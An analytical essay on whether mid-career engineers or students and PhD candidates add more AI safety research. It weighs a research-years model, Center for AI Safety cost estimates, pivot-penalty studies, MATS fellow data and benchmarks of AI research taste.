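AI coding tools have made experience more valuable. Some teams at leading AI companies said their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and teams increasingly hand whole features to AI agents. Senior engineers get much more out of these tools because they notice the AI's bad designs and tell it what to fix. Junior engineers often accept the code as is, and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

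That is encouraging for a career changer with 15 years in software. But employers most lack senior researchers, and a senior engineer doesn't become one in 13 weeks. Engineers leave a fellowship with mature judgement about code but very little practice in choosing research questions. They still need a research supervisor, so they may add to the shortage of mentors in their first year or two. Teichman's interviewees also said that three-month projects are often too short to show who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision.

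Engineering experience is most directly useful in jobs that fellows rarely get. At the leading AI companies, some safety staff put new techniques into production systems, where a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes years of industry experience, but the companies fill these jobs mostly from their own engineering teams. Someone who wants such a job may do better to join a company as an ordinary engineer and move to safety work later.

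Career changers look more promising as research managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, and that a good one need not be a great researcher. Someone who has run an engineering team for ten years already has some of the skills the job requires. The review's author thinks new training programmes would still do a lot of good if they targeted more senior people or filled the remaining gaps in hiring. That view is partly based on Teichman's interviews, so it does not independently support them.

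Teichman described the report as a synthesis of impressions, and employers can forecast their own needs wrongly. A reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up and was told that nobody had formally checked.

### The case for students and for the PhD

Students have longer careers ahead of them, and trying safety research costs them little. A 20-year-old who spends a summer on it gives up a summer job, while an engineer with a family and a London salary can lose tens of thousands of pounds.

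LASR Labs warns that people need many years to learn to recognise promising projects, which is also a good argument for the PhD, since a doctorate provides those years. A student can pick a question, discover 18 months later that it was a bad one and choose the next more carefully, whereas a 13-week fellowship leaves time for perhaps one such mistake.

### Counting research-years

A simple model helps to show when an early start matters more than long training:

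research-years = p × c × q × (H − d)

Here p is the chance that a person enters the field, and c is the share of those entries that would not have happened without the programme. q is the person's yearly output relative to a standard researcher's. H is the number of years from now that safety research by humans will still matter, and d is the delay before the person starts.

Suppose p, c and q are all 1. A career changer who takes a fellowship has a delay of about half a year, and someone starting a PhD has a delay of five. An undergraduate who finishes a degree and then does a fellowship might have a delay of two. If the career changer is 40 and everyone retires at 65, the model gives these results:

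| Years that matter (H) | Career changer | Undergraduate | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 5 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 40 | 24.5 | 38 | 35 |

If human safety research matters for only five more years, a doctoral student will graduate just as it stops mattering. If it matters for ten, the PhD leads to more research only if it makes people more than 1.9 times as productive. With 20 years, that threshold falls to 1.3 (19.5 years of work for the career changer divided by 15 for the PhD graduate). The student's longer career makes a difference only if human safety research still matters after the career changer has retired, which is a bold assumption to make about AI in 2026.

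The model undercounts the output of doctoral students, who publish before they finish. If they work on safety at half of full output during the PhD, they add 2.5 research-years. Their 20-year total rises to 17.5, and they then need a productivity advantage of only about 1.1. The model also overstates the output of career changers, since it assumes they are fully productive on the day their fellowship ends.

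The values of p and c could easily matter more than the delay. Over ten years, the career changer and the undergraduate differ by less than 20% in research-years. If a fellowship caused 30% of the career changers' moves but only 10% of the students', it would add more than three times as many research-years per career changer as per student. The opposite is just as possible, because an engineer who is ready to resign might have switched anyway. No programme has measured c well enough to settle this.

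### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a 2023 analysis for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, contains a much fuller version of this calculation. Its unit is a year's work by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The analysts adjusted for ability, productivity, the relevance of the topic and the chance that someone leaves AI.

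They estimated that undergraduate research stipends would buy 340 of these adjusted years per $1 million, and a student group at a top university would buy 140. Funding a talented scientist directly for a year would buy 170 per $1 million, and funding a PhD student for five years would buy only 35. The PhD figure excludes the student's work after the funding ends, which is the main reason to train someone for five years.

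Timing also mattered a great deal, because the analysts treated research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay. At that rate, a year's work done eight years from now counts for about a sixth of the same work today. They argued that people who enter a small field early have more influence on it, and thought even a 30% yearly discount was plausible.

The Center also modelled three activities for professionals: a prize competition, a workshop and a social event, the last two at a machine-learning conference. It estimated that all three would achieve more per dollar than the student programmes, and that the social event, budgeted at $5,200, would produce 29,000 adjusted years per million dollars. But the participants already worked in machine learning, and the estimates assumed that the events would shift their research topics very slightly. Nobody had to leave a job, so these figures don't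 show what a fellowship for career changers would achieve.

The absolute numbers deserve little trust. The estimate for undergraduate stipends went from 560 to 2,600, then to 18,000 and finally to 340 as the analysts added assumptions, which they called "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". They guessed that an engineer's time was worth a tenth of a research scientist's, so a programme that turned software developers into research engineers would have scored poorly however well it worked.

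### Research after a change of field

Studies of scientists give some idea of how much quality suffers when people switch. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that scientists' work tends to have less impact the further it moves from their earlier work, across fields, career stages and levels of productivity. An anonymous reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of pivoting and some other explanations for the penalty, such as changes in what journals prefer.

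*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a PhD outside their previous discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A reference from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions disadvantage. A fellowship mentor's recommendation could similarly help a physicist moving into AI safety, since Teichman's interviewees trusted a recommendation from a known colleague more than credentials or publications.

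Other studies are more favourable to switching. *Become a better you* (2021) found that scientists who changed direction more had larger gains in impact. This may be partly because people whose early work had little impact have more reason to switch and more room to improve. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average during their first 12 years and more than average later on. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* linked a substantial increase in specialisation (one standard deviation) to about 26% more citations per paper, but the benefit was smaller for experienced researchers.

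The experienced people in these studies were experienced researchers, so their results don't show that any 40-year-old can switch with little loss. The early-career results are probably a better guide for a 40-year-old software engineer, because that person is at the start of a research career, and those results are discouraging. But an engineer who has never published has no earlier research to move away from, so the studies fit former physicists and chemists better than developers. All of the studies also concern science in general, and AI safety is so young that few of its researchers have much more experience in the field than newcomers.

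### What mentors thought of MATS fellows

The closest thing to direct evidence on quality is an unsigned MATS analysis from May 2026. It compares fellows' applications with the ratings mentors later gave them on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that in three cohorts, applicants with higher coding test scores were more likely to get in. When one successful and one unsuccessful applicant were picked at random, the successful one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But the scores did not predict mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

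Coding ability may still help in research, because mentors rated only people who had got in, and MATS had used the test to choose them. An applicant with a mediocre coding score must usually have had another strength, such as research experience, and that can hide a real benefit from coding. The detailed results fit this explanation, since fellows with higher coding scores in all three cohorts got somewhat lower marks for commitment to the mission. Perhaps MATS admitted some strong programmers who had thought less about AI safety. Some of them may have been career changers, though MATS doesn't say.

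In a second analysis, MATS tested how well several parts of the application together predicted mentors' ratings in three cohorts. These included level of education and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence and publication record. They explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings according to the table, but the accompanying text gives a figure below 25% for every cohort. With only 57 fellows in the first cohort, 8% is about what chance alone would produce. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, so there is no clear sign here that fellows with more education did better.

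The ratings are crude. A single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation across the four scores, so a mentor who liked a fellow tended to give that fellow higher scores on all four.

People with research backgrounds have a clearer advantage in publishing. In the two latest cohorts that MATS examined, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the strongest single predictor of whether those applicants published afterwards. A former engineer can therefore expect to start behind a doctoral student on this measure.

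### Which skills AI leaves scarce

Engineering experience is less of an advantage if AI writes the code, as is a doctorate if AI designs the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experimental design by giving AI models and 24 human experts eight machine-learning problems. The model or person decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI agent did all the coding. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

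The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but even at the low end the model was more efficient than the best human attempts. A career changer who spends years learning to run efficient experiments on well-defined problems is therefore learning something AI already does better.

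Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Experimental physicists learn early to measure this kind of variation, and the habit may be one of the more useful things they bring.

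The tasks also had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The problems were fixed in advance, so the test did not measure skill at choosing what to work on.

TasteVal also bears on H, the number of years that matter. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. If human safety research stopped mattering then, H would be about two, and the 40-year-old in the table would contribute 1.5 years while the undergraduate and the doctoral student would contribute nothing. Jaffe and Sherburn call the new forecast a naive extrapolation, and choosing a career based on it would be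 rash. Still, it shows how quickly the case for long training weakens if progress continues at this rate.

To test how well models choose research problems, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the other models scored close to chance.

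The comparison between models and researchers in *TASTE* somewhat favours the researchers. As a reader pointed out in the online discussion of the paper, the researchers talked through their disagreements in pairs before settling on their scores, which the models couldn't do. The reply was that it would indeed be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before these discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If experts disagree this much, an employer will struggle to tell which candidates have research taste, whatever route they took. MATS has tried to test applicants for research taste, but its *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that the test added little to existing scores in predicting which applicants mentors would rank.

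*TASTE* used the judgement of ten researchers as its standard. Baig and colleagues chose them for their experience in AI safety, which ranged from only six months to four years. An engineer who enters the field in 2027 could have four years of experience by 2031, before someone who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 has finished.
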